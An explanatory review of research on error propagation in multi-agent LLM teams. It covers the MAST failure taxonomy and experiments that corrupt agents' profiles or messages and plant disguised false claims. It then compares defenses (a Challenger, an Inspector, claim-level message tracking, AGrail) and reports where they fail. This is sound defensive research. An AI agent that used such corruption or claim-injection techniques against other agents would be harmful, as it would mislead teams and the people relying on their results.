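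A later agent can fail to correct an error because it never received the information it needed, or because it had the information but checked badly. Cemri and colleagues (2025) distinguish these causes in MAST, a taxonomy of failures in agent teams. Its 14 failure types cover departures from the task or role, misunderstandings between agents, and poor verification. In the 851 runs of Liu and colleagues, layered teams more often lost information, while centralized teams had more trouble with verification.

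In a chain, a fact that one agent leaves out can't reach the agents after it. A coordinator receives every worker's output, so it is less likely to lack information, but the team relies on it to judge whether the work is good enough. Liu and colleagues suggest that the coordinator's idea of what to check gradually diverges from what the workers are doing.

The effects of topology and software can't be separated in these runs, because all 256 layered runs came from ChatDev, all 165 centralized runs from Magentic and all 430 shared-pool runs from MetaGPT. If ChatDev's prompts encourage agents to leave things out, layered teams will lose information in these runs even if the layers don't cause the loss.

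Similar patterns reappeared in the 408 runs that used one common program, which is somewhat reassuring. But the researchers divided these runs about evenly among seven kinds of planted fault and one condition with no planted fault, so only about 50 runs show how such teams fail on their own. That is about 13 runs per topology, far too few to compare 14 types of failure.

Failures are hard to identify afterwards, even from the full record of a run. GPT-5.4 scored 0.372 when it assigned MAST failure types to the 851 runs, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Information about the team's topology raised its score to 0.399 and a smaller model's from 0.173 to 0.350. MAST uses a language model to label large numbers of runs, so labeling errors may partly explain the low scores. Still, the results give little reason to expect an agent to notice most failures just because it can read everything.

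### Giving agents the job of checking

Huang and colleagues tested two ways to help a team correct more errors. The Challenger, described above, changes the instructions so that every agent can question what it receives. The Inspector is an additional agent that reads every message between the others and corrects mistakes before passing it on. The table shows programming scores for the Self-collaboration chain with GPT-3.5.

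| | No change | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Coder's profile rewritten | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Coder's messages altered | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

With the rewritten profile, the fault lowered the team's performance by 32.9 points, and the two measures together restored 31.7 of them, the 96.4% recovery that Huang and colleagues highlight. With altered messages, the recovery was 93%. The Challenger alone, which requires no additional agent, recovered 83% and 88% in these two cases.

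In the first row, where no fault was planted, the team still failed on about 39 of the 164 programming problems, and the two measures together solved only about one more. The agents repaired nearly all of the planted damage but almost none of the team's natural errors. This may be because the planted faults broke solutions the coder could otherwise have produced, which a tester built on the same model could restore. A problem that was too hard for the coder was probably too hard for its reviewers as well. High recovery from planted errors is therefore weak evidence of how many ordinary errors the same measures would catch.

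Both measures require extra computation. An Inspector needs at least one model call for each message it reads, so a five-agent chain with four hand-offs would need at least nine calls instead of five. The Challenger needs no extra calls until an agent objects, but every objection leads to more messages.

A checker can also be faulty. Huang and colleagues corrupted two agents at once in AgentVerse, a hierarchical system, on 50 arithmetic questions. Altering only the solver's messages lowered the score from 28% to 20%. Altering the critic's messages as well lowered it to 14%, and altering the planner's instead of the critic's lowered it to 12%. When the agents were corrupted by rewriting their profiles, the score was 14% with a faulty solver and critic but only 2% with a faulty solver and planner, so a working critic did little to help a team that was following the wrong plan.

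Xie and colleagues developed a more elaborate system that checks messages without changing the team's structure. A program breaks each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that follow from the record and returns contradictory ones to the sender with the conflicting evidence. It has three modes for handling uncertain claims. The least strict marks them as unverified and passes them on, the middle one verifies those from influential agents such as coordinators, and the strictest verifies all of them against a knowledge base.

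The researchers compared this with agents that review their own output before sending it (self-reflection), a filter called AGrail that judges whole messages, and a guard that restricts which agent may act next. Each figure is an average over three frameworks and three ways of presenting the false claim.

| Defense | Results free of the false claim | Usable results free of it | Tokens per such result | Seconds |
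|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Message tracking, cheapest | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Message tracking, middle | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Message tracking, strictest | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Guard on who acts next | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

AGrail and the guard kept the claim out of many results, but mostly by preventing the team from finishing its work. Message tracking stopped the claim and usually still let the team produce a usable result. The tracking mode that used the fewest tokens achieved most of the benefit. The strictest mode used 2.7 times as many tokens and produced five more usable results per hundred.

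Xie and colleagues write that their system prevents the final spread of an error in at least 89% of runs, but 89% is the average for its cheapest mode, not a minimum. In LangGraph, that mode stopped only 58% of the claims disguised as company policy. The average also includes plainly stated claims, which agents rarely adopt even without the system. For disguised claims alone, the cheapest mode stopped 86%, compared with 6% for self-reflection.

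Self-reflection did badly here, whereas the Challenger worked well for programs. The types of error probably explain this difference as much as the methods do. An agent can find a bug by reasoning about the code, but it needs outside evidence to detect errors such as an out-of-date notice about a company's data source.

Detecting an error isn't enough to keep it out of the results either. When the researchers let their strictest system identify false claims but not block them or send them back, only 3% of results were free of the false claim, about the same as with no defense. The team of agents still used 34,991 tokens, compared with 7,365 without a defense.

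The fitted transmission rates suggest that the system works mainly by keeping agents from adopting a claim. In LangGraph, the rate per link fell from 0.42 to 0.07 in the least resource-intensive mode, and the share of agents that had adopted the claim by the end fell from 80% to 18%. Agents did not drop claims they had already adopted at a higher rate. The system therefore depends on stopping an error early and on having a correct record to compare it with. If the program had confirmed the revenue of 840 before any agent read the filing correctly, it would send back the correct figure of 480 as a contradiction.
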